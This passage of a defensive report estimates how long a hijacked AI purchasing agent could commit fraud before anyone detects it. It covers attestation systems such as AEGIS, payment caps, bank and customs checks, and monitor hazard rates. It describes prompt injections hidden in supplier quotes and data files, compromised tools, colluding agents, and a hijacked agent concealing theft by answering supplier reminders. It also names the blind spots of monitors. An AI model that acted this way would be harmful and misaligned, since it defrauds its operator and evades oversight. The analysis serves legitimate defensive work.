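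The last row of the table is the most serious gap, because reconciliation is weakest against the type of fraud that dishonest buyers commit most often. The overpriced levers pass the three-way match, and the bank statement doesn't reveal the overcharge because the payment matches the invoice. A colluding supplier won't complain either. In ACFE's survey, 83 percent of frauds by purchasing staff involved corruption, a category that includes kickbacks and rigged bids.

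Frauds by three or more people caused a median loss of $324,000, compared with $55,000 for one person acting alone. The median duration was 12 months for both.

### Proof that nobody has altered the agent

Cryptographic attestation lets a computer prove what software it is running. A protected component calculates a hash of the software, as AP2 does with a merchant's document, and signs the hash. A verifier compares it with the approved one. For a purchasing agent, the hash could cover the model, its standing instructions and its tool descriptions. A tampered model or an altered tool description would fail the next check.

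Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, point out that SPIFFE, a common standard for identifying cloud software, shows which machine or container is running but not which model. They propose tying an agent's identity to a hash of its model and also checking whether its behaviour still fits that model. The behavioural check matters because their framework doesn't rely on protected hardware, so a compromised server could report the approved hash while running something else.

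An agent's memory is harder to attest because it is supposed to change. An accurate note about a late delivery changes the hash just as a false one does. The operator could record where each note came from, so that a sentence from a supplier's email isn't mistaken for an instruction from staff.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, extend attestation from software to behaviour. Their prototype, AEGIS, protects agents on shared scientific computers. It works as follows:

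1. Before a job starts, the operator declares which files, network addresses and tools the agent may use, and how much data it may send.
2. Software on the computer records the agent's requests to open files, run programs or connect to a network.
3. Every second, it signs the record and sends it to a verifier on the same cluster.
4. The verifier compares the record with the declared limits. Depending on the severity, AEGIS then slows the agent down, cuts off its files, suspends it or ends the job and cancels its credentials.

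Li and colleagues tried four attacks: instructions hidden in a shared data file, instructions left in a temporary folder by another user's job, a compromised tool, and two agents working together to smuggle data out. AEGIS detected all four in each of three trials, with a median delay of about half a second.

The half-second delay comes from the design of the test, in which Li and colleagues launched each attack midway through a one-second interval and the verifier received the evidence at the end. The delay was 50 milliseconds with a 0.1-second interval and five seconds with a ten-second interval. The comparison takes almost no time. An attack that began at a random moment would also go undetected for half an interval on average, just as a discrepancy goes undetected for about 15 days on average under monthly reconciliation.

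AEGIS raised no false alarms on 42 honest actions, but a test that small can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about 7 percent.

Ordinary attestation can't detect a bad decision by an unaltered agent. If an agent obeys a command hidden in a supplier's quote, its model, instructions and tools are still the ones the operator approved, so the hash is correct. AEGIS can detect the problem when the command makes the agent break a declared limit. For example, if a purchasing agent's limits included a protected list of bank accounts, AEGIS could catch a payment to any other account. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that an action within the limits isn't a violation. An order for 5,000 levers at €9 from an approved supplier, sent with the usual tool, would pass however often AEGIS checked.

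### Capping the loss while nobody has noticed

All these checks leave some delay, and in ACFE's survey, 56 percent of victims recovered none of the stolen money and only 15 percent recovered all of it. An operator can reduce the damage by limiting how much the agent can lose before anyone notices.

The table applies four safeguards to two thefts. The first is the earlier example of five weekly payments of €30,000 to a false account. In the second, the agent sends 20 payments of €30,000 to a new account in one night.

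| Safeguard | Weekly payments redirected | Twenty payments in one night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | €150,000 | €600,000 |
| Limit of €30,000 per payment | €150,000 | €600,000 |
| Limit of €35,000 per week | €150,000 | €30,000 |
| Permission ends after 14 days unless a person checks the accounts | €60,000 | €600,000 |
| Confirmation before the first payment to a new account | €0 | €0 |

The limit per payment does not help here because the agent can pay again. The weekly limit stops the sudden theft but not the slow one, because it must allow the company's normal business and the slow theft takes exactly the normal amount. A system outside the agent also has to enforce the limit. The threats that Ramil and colleagues say their framework should block include an agent that overspends its budget or continues after its permission has expired.

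An expiry date on an agent's permission to make payments would limit how long a theft could last, even if nobody detected it. In the system Laws and colleagues studied, the tokens that let one agent contact another carry an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. A payment permission could work the same way. But if a manager renews it every fortnight without looking at the accounts, the theft continues.

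Signed authorisations, such as AP2's mandates, make such limits harder to evade because the agent can't change what a person has signed. The agent can then spend at most the total of its unexpired authorisations, so an operator should add them up rather than check only the largest. A signature doesn't help if the agent put a false account number in the draft and the signer didn't check that number against an independent record.

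For a company with few suppliers, confirming changed bank details by phone is the cheapest of these safeguards. Before the first payment to a new account, an employee calls the supplier on a number already on file, not one from the message announcing the change. In the earlier example, the clerk made this call on 7 April, after five payments. Calling on 9 March would have saved the full €150,000. The agent must not be able to make the call, record its result or edit the phone number.

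A front company will confirm its own account number, so the call doesn't help with overpriced levers, but a price limit does. If a person has to approve any lever that costs more than 10 percent above the usual €6, the outsider can take at most €3,000 from an order of 5,000. The limit should be based on a price that a person has set. If it is based on the last price paid, the agent can raise the price by 10 percent with each order and exceed €9 on the fifth.

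## Checks by banks and customs, and the time left to stop a transfer

An operator that reconciles its records every night can notice a payment to the wrong account within two days, but it can't get the money back by itself. Only a bank can freeze an account, and only a carrier or customs officer can stop a container. Banks and customs authorities also run their own checks, which may catch what the operator missed. An alarm is far more useful while the money or goods can still be stopped.

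### What the bank checks, and when

Suppose the bicycle maker's agent sends €30,000 to the outsider's account on a Tuesday morning. The table shows the payment's path through a bank. The reporting deadline comes from American law, and the other times are rough because they vary from bank to bank.

| Stage | What the bank does | Usual time | Can it stop this payment? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sanctions screening | Compares names with lists of banned people and companies | Seconds, or days if a person has to rule out a false match | Only if the outsider is on a list |
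| Fraud monitoring | Scores the payment before releasing it | Seconds at most | Yes, if the score is high enough |
| Money-laundering monitoring | Looks for patterns across many payments | Overnight or monthly | Rarely |
| Alert review | An analyst reads the alert | Hours to weeks | Only if the bank is holding the payment |
| Report to the authorities | Files a suspicious activity report | Up to 30 days after detection, or 60 without a suspect | No |

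Sanctions screening catches people a government has already listed, and a thief's newly opened account is unlikely to belong to one of them. For instant euro payments, EU banks check their own customers against the EU's list at least once a day instead of screening each transfer.

A check of the payee's name is more useful here. FATF (2026) includes this check, "confirmation of payee", among its tools against online fraud. The bank compares the name the payer entered with the name on the account, so it would give a warning if the payment had the supplier's name but the outsider's account number. Banks in the euro area have had to offer the check for euro transfers since October 2025. But it doesn't cover accounts in Taiwan, and companies that send payments in batches can opt out. If the warning goes to the compromised agent, the agent may also confirm the payment anyway.

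Analysts then have to divide their attention among many alerts. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, tests new financial technology through its Innovation Hub. The hub's report *Project Aurora* cites estimates that 90 to 95 percent of money-laundering alerts are false. An analyst who clears ten or twenty honest customers for every suspicious one could easily clear the bicycle maker too, since it has years of normal payments and a plausible reason to pay new suppliers.

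### A report can be on time and still too late

American banks must file a suspicious activity report within 30 days of first detecting facts that may justify one. They can take another 30 days if they haven't identified a suspect. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury bureau that receives the reports, also gives an optional timetable for continuing activity, with a first report on day 30 and a second on day 150.

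Suppose a bank detects the agent's first false payment on the day it happens and does nothing except follow that timetable. At €30,000 a week, the outsider has received five payments (€150,000) by the first report and 22 (€660,000) by the second. The real delay could be longer, because the timetable starts when the bank finds suspicious facts, and an alert may have waited in a queue before then.

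A sensible bank would act sooner than the reporting rules require. The rules don't prevent it from refusing the next payment or phoning the finance director, and FinCEN encourages banks to notify law enforcement immediately about online fraud. The EU is stricter than the American timetable, since banks there must report promptly and normally may not carry out a payment they suspect until they have reported it. This restriction helps only if the bank becomes suspicious before the money leaves.

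Even when a bank reports a suspicious transfer quickly, investigators may not act on it quickly. Financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, or about 13,000 a day, according to FinCEN. The US tax authority's criminal investigators found such reports, or reports of large cash payments, about the main suspect in 88.6 percent of the cases they opened, but only 11.7 percent of their investigations began with one. Investigators seem to use the reports mostly to learn more about people they already suspect, so the reports are more useful as evidence than as early warnings.

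The operator may never hear about the report either. Banks are generally not allowed to tell the people involved that they have filed one, in case the launderer flees. But the bank can still ask the operator whether a payment is genuine.

### Would banks catch more together?

The bicycle maker's bank sees €30,000 leave, and the receiving bank sees it arrive and move on to three other banks. Each bank sees a fairly ordinary transaction, but the whole pattern might look like laundering. Several projects have tested whether banks could catch more by combining their data.

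Aurora used simulated data covering 155,250 people and companies, 29 financial institutions and six countries over two months. The BIS Innovation Hub included two kinds of laundering in the data: long chains of transfers, and deposits split to stay below reporting thresholds. Ordinary rules, applied at one institution at a time, caught at most 25 percent of the launderers. A machine-learning model using payment data from all six countries caught about 80 percent.

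In a later summary, the BIS Innovation Hub describes this as up to three times more detection. But much of the gain came from replacing the rules with machine learning, which caught more than twice as many launderers even when each institution worked alone. Sharing data then raised the proportion of launderers caught from a little over half to about 80 percent, at most a 1.6-fold increase. Sharing did more to reduce false alarms. Compared with the rules, most of the trained models cut false alarms by about 40 percent within single institutions and by about 75 percent with a national view.

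The improvement was smaller in *Project Hertha*, run by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England. It simulated a year of British retail payments, with 308 million transactions between 1.8 million accounts at eight banks, and hid 2,000 laundering schemes among them. The models learned from the first nine months, then tried to find illicit accounts in the last three by flagging 1 percent of all accounts.

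Banks working alone found 44 percent of the illicit accounts. The operator of the payment system, which could see transfers between all the banks but knew little about the customers, found 39 percent. When the banks added the operator's risk scores to their own models, they found 49 percent. The scores helped most with types of scheme that were not in the models' training data, where the share found rose from 33 to 41 percent.

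Hertha's results suggest that looking only for unusual activity is a poor way to catch hijacked agents. Using the payment system's data, models trained on confirmed past cases found 39 percent of the illicit accounts, while models that only looked for anomalies found 6 percent. But banks have very few confirmed cases of compromised purchasing agents to train on. Hertha left out business accounts, so its percentages don't apply to a bicycle maker that pays a supplier in Taiwan.

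Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, tested federated learning with 13 institutions. In this method, a model trains at each bank in turn and the customer data stay there. Trained on ten million artificial transactions, the model was twice as effective at recognising known frauds as one trained at a single bank. Swift gives no starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 5 to 10 percent or from 45 to 90. Its head of AI hopes this kind of collaboration will let banks stop fraud in minutes instead of hours or days, but Swift was still planning its tests on real transactions.

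These projects measured how much the models caught but not how soon. A higher detection rate could shorten the delay, though perhaps not by much. If a bank had a 44 percent chance of finding an illicit account each quarter, independent of earlier quarters, finding it would take 6.8 months on average. At 49 percent, it would take 6.1 months, about three weeks less. Aurora also can't show how sharing affects slow schemes, because none of its simulated schemes lasted more than 14 days.

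Banks have begun sharing information in practice, but there is less to learn from this so far. Five Singapore banks have started pooling transaction data so that AI can look for scams, according to PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026), and the country's central bank plans to start a study of a shared detection system in 2027. In the United States, more than 7,200 financial institutions have registered to exchange information about suspected laundering. But only about 65,000 suspicious activity reports, or 1.4 percent of the total, mentioned such an exchange in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN. Some banks may share information without mentioning it, but the figure suggests that permission isn't enough to make sharing common.

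Regulators are still widening that permission. FinCEN has told American banks that they may share fraud data in real time, according to American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* (2026). The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would require payment firms to monitor transactions and would also let them exchange specified information about fraud, as Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation* explains. The regulation's final compromise text dates from April 2026, according to *The PSR and PSD3 move forward* by Huertas, Schwerdtfeger and Schmidt.

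European tax authorities have the longest experience with a live system of this kind. Since 2019 they have used a tool called Transaction Network Analysis to look for carousel fraud, in which a company buys goods free of value-added tax (VAT) from another EU country, charges its customer the tax and disappears without paying it. The tool links sellers and buyers across borders, so tax officers can see when a new company is in the middle of a suspicious chain. Much of its data comes from the lists of cross-border sales that companies usually file monthly, so a sale on 1 March may not appear until well into April. From July 2030, companies will have to report such sales invoice by invoice, which should remove most of that delay.

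### Holding a payment, and when it becomes final

A bank that becomes suspicious before the money leaves can hold the payment. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) says a bank may hold it for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. News reports often call this a 72-hour delay, counting only the time added to the ordinary one business day.

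A hold of four business days leaves enough time to call Taiwan, but someone has to make the call before the hold ends. In the earlier example, the clerk called the supplier a week after the software's alert, so a hold that began with the alert would probably have run out first.

The FCA notes that British banks can hold suspicious payments but aren't obliged to, so an operator can't rely on them to do it. More countries should soon have similar powers, since FATF's revised standards require tools for suspending payments or freezing accounts.

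Faster payments leave less time to check or stop a transfer. An instant euro transfer reaches the other account within ten seconds, at any hour. After that, the sending bank can only ask the receiving bank to freeze whatever is left. FATF is concerned that instant and cross-border channels lack adequate safeguards, according to CMS's *FATF warnings on risks of cyber enabled fraud*.

A stablecoin payment becomes final within seconds on some blockchains and in about a quarter of an hour on others, and there is no receiving bank that could hold the money. The company that issues the stablecoin can often freeze tokens at a particular address, but a thief can exchange them within a few minutes for another asset that the issuer doesn't control. So nearly all the protection for an agent with a funded wallet has to come before the payment.

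### How much money comes back

When a victim reports a fraudulent transfer, the FBI's Recovery Asset Team asks the receiving bank to freeze the account. If the thief has already moved the money to another account, the team can follow it there and request another freeze. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion and froze 58 percent of the money, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026).

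The figures for international transfers are that total minus the domestic figures in the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. The last row shows a similar programme that FinCEN runs with foreign governments.

| Transfers | Money reported | Frozen | Share frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FBI, within the United States | $833 million | $507 million | 61 percent |
| FBI, international | $331 million | $172 million | 52 percent |
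| FinCEN, international, fiscal year 2025 | $363 million | $182 million | 50 percent |

The last two rows probably overlap because the FBI passes international cases to FinCEN's team, so nobody should add them together.

Even when money is frozen, victims may not get it back. Of the $363 million that victims reported to the international programme, FinCEN counted only $95.5 million, or 26 percent, as returned to them. More may be returned as courts release frozen funds.

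An operator with a slow alarm should expect much worse rates than these, which cover only cases where a victim noticed the fraud, reported it and got help from the team. By contrast, more than half of the victims in ACFE's survey of company fraud recovered nothing, and the frauds against them had usually lasted for months.

In the bicycle maker's case, the clerk discovers the false account on 7 April, the day of the fifth weekly payment. The outsider has had at least a week to move the first four. A recall might save most of the fifth, but €120,000 is probably gone. If the clerk had discovered it on 11 March, only one payment, a day old, would have been at risk.

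The FBI tells victims to ask their own bank for a recall immediately, provide any indemnity documents the bank needs, and file a complaint with full transaction details. The indemnity protects the receiving bank if the recall was a mistake. An operator can prepare by finding out which forms its bank requires and who can sign them on a weekend. It should also expect some thefts to be harder to recover than a single wire, because some account takeovers involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different accounts at several banks.

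A quick report can also help other victims. In March 2025 a home buyer in Missouri received false instructions to wire more than $1.3 million for a property. When the FBI's team had the receiving account frozen, it learned that other victims had sent money there too.

### The cost of holding honest payments

Payment companies object that delaying transfers mostly inconveniences honest customers. Alex Reddish of Tribe Payments said in Vixio's *UK's 72-Hour Payment Delay Rules Disappoint Industry* that the British rules were well-intentioned but would add friction the industry had worked hard to remove.

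The objection is persuasive if a bank holds every payment its software flags. An agent that makes 500 payments a day could set off about 32 false alarms daily, as in the earlier example. If the bank held each of those payments for four days and they averaged €2,000, about 130 payments worth €260,000 in total would be on hold at any time.

Delaying a €30,000 payment by four days costs only €16 in interest at 5 percent a year. Holding up the goods can cost far more. A supplier may refuse to load the container until it has the money, and the next ship may leave a week later. A factory with only three days of brake levers left would then have to stop its assembly line. Small suppliers may also need the cash to pay their own staff.

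The operator and its bank can avoid most of this burden by holding only payments that differ from the agent's usual business. If 1 percent of the 500 daily payments go to a new account, the clerk has five to check each day and can clear most of them by phone before lunch. The operator could also hold unusually large payments and shipments whose route or recipient has changed.

Each of these triggers would catch a different theft. The weekly payments of €30,000 have a normal value, so only the new account would trigger a hold. Extra carbon fibre for a supposed subcontractor abroad might come from a familiar supplier at a normal price, but its destination would be new. An order for €9 levers from a front company that the operator has already approved would set off none of the three triggers if €45,000 is a normal amount for the agent. Targeted holds are a cheap way to stop redirected payments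 and diverted goods, but they won't catch a slow overcharge.

### A container passes through customs

Customs officers check goods, and they get more time than banks because ships are slow. A container of levers from Taiwan to Rotterdam goes through five stages:

1. At least 24 hours before loading, the carrier or its agent sends EU customs a description of the cargo, the shipper and the recipient.
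2. Software scores the risk. If the danger is serious, customs can order the carrier not to load the container.
3. The importer's broker files an import declaration with the price, quantity, product code and origin. If nothing looks wrong, customs can release the goods within hours of their arrival.
4. Officers select some shipments for a closer look. They may ask for documents, scan the container or open it, which can add several days.
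5. After release, customs can audit the company's books. EU authorities can generally claim unpaid duty for three years, so an audit may come long after someone has used or sold the goods.

The share of containers that customs officers open varies widely between countries, and published counts often mix openings with scans and paperwork checks. Suppose officers open one in 50 at random. An outsider who sends one suspicious container a week would go 50 weeks on average before officers opened one, and would have a 35 percent chance of getting through a whole year. Risk scoring should lead officers to open an unknown trader's containers sooner than random selection would. It may have the opposite effect for a hijacked agent, because the agent trades under the bicycle maker's good reputation and customs authorities inspect trusted companies less often.

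Opening a container exposes misdescribed goods, such as carbon fibre declared as packing material. It wouldn't expose the inflated price of the €9 lever, since officers would find 5,000 levers, exactly as declared. An inflated price also makes the bicycle maker pay more duty, so officers looking for lost revenue have little reason to question it. If a shipment doesn't exist, nobody files a declaration, so customs officers don't expect it and won't notice that it never arrives.

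### Prices, trade statistics and ship positions

Customs and tax authorities can look for false trades in data without opening shipments. The simplest method compares a declared price with other prices for the same product. It can run as soon as the declaration arrives, before customs releases the goods, but the product categories are broad. One international code covers all bicycle brakes and their parts, from a cheap lever to a complete hydraulic disc brake, so a lever declared at €6 or €9 would not stand out, though one at €900 would.

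Authorities can also compare one country's exports with another's imports. Innocent differences such as freight costs make this unreliable for single shipments, and the published statistics come out late. Suppose the levers leave Taiwan in early March and reach Rotterdam in April. The EU publishes its trade figures about six or seven weeks after the end of each month, so the April imports appear in mid-June, more than three months after the levers left. Even then, the figures combine the bicycle maker's purchases with everyone else's. Customs authorities can compare individual declarations much sooner, but they first need a reason to ask their colleagues abroad for them.

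Ship tracking is the fastest of the three. Large ships broadcast their identity and position every few seconds, and tracking services collect the signals by radio and satellite. An operator can check within a day whether the ship on its bill of lading left Taiwan, which would expose a phantom shipment on an invented voyage. But a careful thief would name a real ship on a real voyage, and the operator would then have to ask the carrier which containers are on board, because the signal doesn't show that. A gap in the signal can mean that a ship is hiding a visit to a banned port, or only that reception was poor.

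| Method | What it catches | Earliest useful time | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price comparison | Extreme prices | At declaration | A modest markup |
| Matching two countries' records | Different declarations in each country | Days for single declarations; months for statistics | A false price that both sides declare |
| Ship tracking | Invented voyages, hidden port calls | Within a day | False contents on a real ship |

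These methods are slower or less precise than the operator's own records for detecting most frauds against the operator. They are more useful when an outsider uses the company as cover.

### The last chance to stop the goods

An operator that wants to stop a shipment has to match its records while it can still intercept the goods. The time available depends on the shipment's direction and means of transport.

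| Last chance | Time available | What to compare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Container to the EU, before loading | Customs data due 24 hours before loading | Order, booking and declared contents |
| Container at sea | About five weeks from Taiwan | Carrier's record of the recipient; any late change |
| Container at port, before release | Hours, or days with an inspection | Declaration, invoice and contents |
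| Export by sea, before loading | Customs data due 24 hours before loading | Sales order, recipient and product |
| Export by lorry, before leaving the EU | Customs data due one hour before departure | Sales order, recipient and product |
| Delivery within the EU | Until the driver unloads | Delivery address and order |

A nightly match is fast enough for a container that will spend five weeks at sea. It is also just about fast enough for an export by sea, if the agent files the data on time and someone reads the result. It is too slow for a lorry, because if the agent books one at noon to take surplus carbon fibre to a front company outside the EU, the goods may cross the border before the software runs that night. The operator therefore needs a check at its own warehouse door, where a worker compares the recipient with an order that the agent can't edit.

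To stop a container at sea, the operator usually asks the carrier to hold it at the next port or refuse to deliver it to the named recipient. The carrier will want to know who has the right to the goods. If the compromised agent has already transferred the bill of lading to the outsider's company, the operator may need a court order, and five weeks may not be enough time to get one. Once a recipient has unloaded the goods, the operator would have to go to the police or sue to recover them.

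### When the supplier is the one with the intruder

Sometimes the first warning has to come from another company. Suppose an intruder breaks into the Taiwanese supplier's email, reads its unpaid invoices and writes to the bicycle maker's agent from the supplier's real address, giving a new account number. The agent's software is unaltered and the message looks genuine, so only the supplier has evidence of the break-in.

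Such warnings often arrive late. PYMNTS's *Supplier Hacks Leave CFOs Waiting Too Long to Find Out* (2026) reports recurring delays, interventions by lawyers and disagreements over who has to notify whom. It describes a particular risk for mid-sized companies that outsource their payments and other financial work, because a supplier's weakness can cause them losses when the notice is delayed.

Before a supplier can warn its customers, it has to discover the intruder and then decide to tell them. If discovery takes 14 days, the median in Mandiant's investigations, and the lawyers take another week to decide, the warning arrives three weeks after the break-in. An agent that pays weekly will have made three payments by then.

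Notification laws offer limited help. EU data-protection law gives companies 72 hours to report most breaches of personal data to the authorities, but a stolen list of unpaid invoices between two companies may contain little or no personal data. The bicycle maker can instead set a deadline in its supplier contracts, such as 24 hours to report any intrusion into email, invoicing or software that connects to the agent. In this example, that would cut the wait from 21 days to 15, but it wouldn't help the supplier discover the intruder any sooner.

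A phone call before the first payment to a new account would expose the false number, so the operator can avoid some of the loss without a warning. A hidden command in one of the supplier's genuine quotes is harder to guard against. The operator may not learn that the quotes it has received since 1 March are suspect until the supplier notifies it. It then has to find everything the agent read from that supplier, delete any notes the agent made from it, and check every order and payment that followed.

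## Estimating the delay for a compromised agent

A supplier's warning, an unpaid bill, an audit or a customs inspection can expose a compromised agent. Nobody has recorded enough compromised agents to say how soon any of these usually happens. But evidence from human fraud, monitors and banks allows a rough estimate for one company, which is enough to compare safeguards.

### One company and three schemes

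The bicycle maker's agent makes 500 transactions a day with 100 suppliers and customers. The company has ordinary controls: a clerk who reconciles the accounts every month, a yearly audit and its bank's usual checks. An outsider uses the agent in one of three ways:

- The agent sends the weekly €30,000 payment for the Taiwanese supplier to a new account.
- The agent buys 5,000 levers a week from a colluding supplier at €6.60 instead of €6, which costs the company €3,000 a week.
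- The agent orders extra carbon fibre and once a month sends €20,000 worth of it, without the export permit it needs, to a front company abroad. The front company pays for it.

Each input below is labeled "measured" if someone tested it on software, "borrowed" if it comes from cases in which people committed or fell for the fraud, or "assumed" if it is a guess. No input comes from a real compromised agent.

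### Redirected payments end when the supplier complains

The closest evidence comes from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which counts 1,217 cases in 2025 in which a criminal tricked a business into paying a real bill into the wrong account. The businesses made 2,092 such payments, or 1.7 per case, up from 1.3 in 2020. UK Finance doesn't publish the intervals between payments. The average time from the first payment to the last would be about five days if payments were a week apart, and about 22 days if they were a month apart. This section uses five days as the low estimate and 22 as the central one.

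Two cases described by the Ohio Auditor of State fit this range fairly well. In one, a county made two payments totaling $450,121 before anyone discovered the fraud. In the other, a school district sent $41,500 to a false supplier in October and November 2024, so the payments spanned two months at most.

The delay here depends on how soon the supplier acts on a missed payment, not on how many transactions the agent makes. According to the Arizona Auditor General's *Fraud Alert* (2023), thieves choose large suppliers with recurring payments because an unpaid supplier will soon notice. A compromised agent could gain time by answering the supplier's reminders itself, so the high estimate assumes that the supplier waits 90 days before it stops shipping and phones a manager.

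The estimate for this scheme needs no correction for undetected cases, since a supplier that is owed €30,000 a week will eventually ask for it. The median of 14 days for computer intrusions is a poorer comparison because some attackers reveal themselves, which a thief collecting a payment every Tuesday would not do. Mandiant reports that the attackers told the victim about the intrusion in 14 percent of its 2025 cases.

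### Overcharging can outlast the people who might notice it

Kickbacks from suppliers are a form of corruption, which featured in 61 percent of the frauds against manufacturers in ACFE's survey. The median corruption case lasted 12 months and cost $12,500 a month. The colluding supplier's €3,000 a week is €13,000 a month, so the hypothetical scheme is a typical size.

The 12-month figure needs two corrections, one downward and one upward. Investigators reported their largest cases, so a typical detected fraud may have lasted as little as four months. The central estimate uses eight months, halfway between four and 12. Dyck and colleagues estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are ever caught. If the rest escape because the thief stops first, a scheme that never stops by itself would take three times as long to catch, or 24 months.

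The low estimate is four months, assuming operators catch every such scheme. The high estimate starts from 16 months, the median without tips from employees, and assumes that only 24 percent of frauds are caught, the bottom of Dyck and colleagues' range. Dividing 16 by 0.24 gives 67 months.

Tips and audits expose most of these frauds, so detection follows the calendar.

### Rerouted goods may outlast the agent

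Because the bicycle maker has no loss to investigate, discovery depends mostly on the authorities. Company frauds discovered through the police had lasted a median of 24 months. Nobody has measured what share of illegal exports is ever caught. If we assume that one third are caught, as for corporate fraud, the central estimate is 72 months.

That is slightly longer than the evidence on cartels suggests. Studies of the United States, the European Union and Spain put the chance of discovery between 11 and 17 percent a year, which would give a median between 45 and 71 months. But those rates are upper limits, so the median could be longer. The low estimate is three months, the time it took to expose the server orders in the name of Thai companies. The high estimate is 156 months, the length of the electronic parts scheme, although investigators may have recognised that scheme earlier.

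Detection by border checks depends on the number of shipments, but one shipment a month gives officers few chances to catch the scheme. The estimate therefore treats detection as depending on elapsed time, not on the number of shipments. Few companies will keep the same agent for six years, so under the central estimate the company will most likely replace it without ever learning of the scheme.

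| Input | Value | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transactions, trading partners and sums at stake | As above | Assumed |
| Payments per redirected-payment case | 1.7 | Borrowed, from UK Finance |
| Interval between those payments | A week or a month | Assumed |
| Longest time the supplier waits | 90 days | Assumed |
| Duration of detected overcharging | 4, 8 or 16 months | Borrowed, from ACFE, with assumed corrections |
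| Share of overcharging ever caught | All, a third or 24 percent | All: assumed; the others: borrowed, from Dyck and colleagues |
| Duration of detected rerouting | 3, 24 or 156 months | Borrowed, from the Department of Justice, ACFE and FATF |
| Share of rerouting ever caught | A third, in the central estimate | Assumed |

The next table assumes that the company suspends the agent on the day of detection. The loss is the amount taken by the end of the median delay, before any of it is recovered. For rerouted goods, it is the value of the fibre shipped, since the company itself loses little.

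| Scheme | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redirected payments | 5 days; €30,000 | 22 days; €120,000 | 90 days; €390,000 |
| Overcharging | 4 months; €52,000 | 24 months; €312,000 | 67 months; €871,000 |
| Rerouted goods | 3 months; €60,000 | 72 months; €1.44 million | 156 months; €3.12 million |

The ranges for the last two schemes are so wide that the central figures are not very reliable on their own. The figures are more useful as a starting point for asking how much a new monitor would help.

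### Hazard rates add up

If a monitor has a constant hazard rate, its median delay gives the rate:

hazard rate = ln 2 ÷ median delay

Suppose tips and audits take a median of 12 months to catch a scheme, and a software monitor takes a median of two. Their detection rates are 0.693 ÷ 12 = 0.058 a month and 0.693 ÷ 2 = 0.347 a month. If the two work independently, their combined rate is the sum, 0.404 a month. The median time until at least one of them catches the scheme is 0.693 ÷ 0.404, or about 1.7 months.

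Using both methods shortens the delay by more than ten months compared with the slow method alone, but by only nine days compared with the fast method alone.

The durations in ACFE's survey allow a check on the constant rate.

| Duration of the fraud | Predicted from a 12-month median | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 6 months | 29 percent | 33 percent |
| More than 36 months | 12.5 percent | 13 percent |
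| More than 60 months | 3 percent | 5 percent |

The fit is good, with slightly too many very short and very long frauds. It covers only frauds that someone caught, however.

Rates can't be added together when one of the events always happens on a fixed date. If the supplier always complains on day 22, another monitor helps only if it catches the scheme before then.

### When two monitors fail together

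Suppose the bicycle maker buys a second software monitor that is just as good as the first. If both sometimes catch a scheme at the same moment, for the same reason, the second adds less than its full rate:

combined rate = first rate + second rate − rate at which both catch it together

The table includes the tips and audits.

| Second monitor | Combined rate per month | Median delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
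| None | 0.404 | 1.7 months |
| Independent of the first | 0.751 | 0.9 months |
| Half of its catches coincide with the first's | 0.578 | 1.2 months |
| Same model and same data as the first | 0.404 | 1.7 months |
| An attacker has disabled both | 0.058 | 12 months |

A second copy of the same monitor adds nothing when the first is working, and a single attack can defeat both, leaving the company to rely on tips and audits.

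Leytes (2026), in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, simulated such an attack on the companies that supply banks with AI for tasks such as fraud screening. Leytes works at NICE Actimize, which sells such software. The simulation has 60 vendors and 220 banks, and each simulated day runs as follows:

1. A compromised vendor may infect any other vendor that serves one of the same banks, with a 10 percent chance for each.
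2. It may also damage the banks it serves. A bank's impairment is a number between 0 and 1, and each hit raises it by 0.10 to 0.35.
3. Badly impaired banks pass losses on to banks that have lent them money.
4. Each compromised vendor has an 18 percent chance of recovering.

The largest vendor serves 194 of the 220 banks. When an attacker compromises it with a poisoned update, about 40 percent of the banks are impaired by day four. The number of impaired banks peaks at 128 on day 12, a week after infections among the vendors peak.

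If the bicycle maker also bought its payment monitor from that vendor, its bank would have a 58 percent chance of being among the 128. If each monitor were down 1 percent of the time, two independent monitors would both be down 0.01 percent of the time. If every failure were an attack like this one, two monitors from the same vendor would both be down 0.58 percent of the time, or 58 times as often.

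These figures illustrate the mechanism but are not a forecast. Leytes did not calibrate the simulation to real vendors or banks, and chose the concentration that makes the largest vendor so dangerous. In Leytes's account of the attack, fraud screening misses more cases in the first three days, but the simulation calculates only general impairment. Treating an impaired bank's monitor as switched off is a further assumption.

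Buying from a second vendor offers limited protection in this simulation, because an attack on a top vendor spreads to 43 of the 60 vendors on average. The simulation probably exaggerates this spread because, as Leytes acknowledges, real attackers need shared code or login systems to get from one vendor to another, and a shared customer isn't enough. Vendor size matters more, since compromising ten small vendors at once impaired only about 27 banks.

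For the bicycle maker, shared data is a more common danger than a shared vendor. If its payment monitor, reconciliation software and auditor all read the agent's own log, an outsider who can alter that log can mislead all three.

### Four designs, one at a time and together

The company now tries four improvements. Continuous reconciliation compares its records every night, using copies of the vendor file and the list of approved recipients that the agent can't edit. Random test transactions run four times a day, spread over the 100 trading partners, so each partner's dealings are tested every 25 days on average. Pooled bank data lets the banks share what they know about suspicious accounts. The hold delays the first payment to a new account until the confirming phone call.

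| Design | Redirected payments | Overcharging | Rerouted goods | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous reconciliation | Detection after 9 days | No effect | 10 percent chance per shipment | Assumed |
| Random tests | Every relevant test exposes it | 10 percent chance per relevant test | 2 percent chance per relevant test | Assumed |
| Pooled bank data | Adds 0.031 a month | Adds 0.003 a month | Adds 0.031 a month | 0.031: measured, in a simulation; its use here: assumed |
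| Hold and phone call | Call on the next day | No effect | No effect | Assumed |

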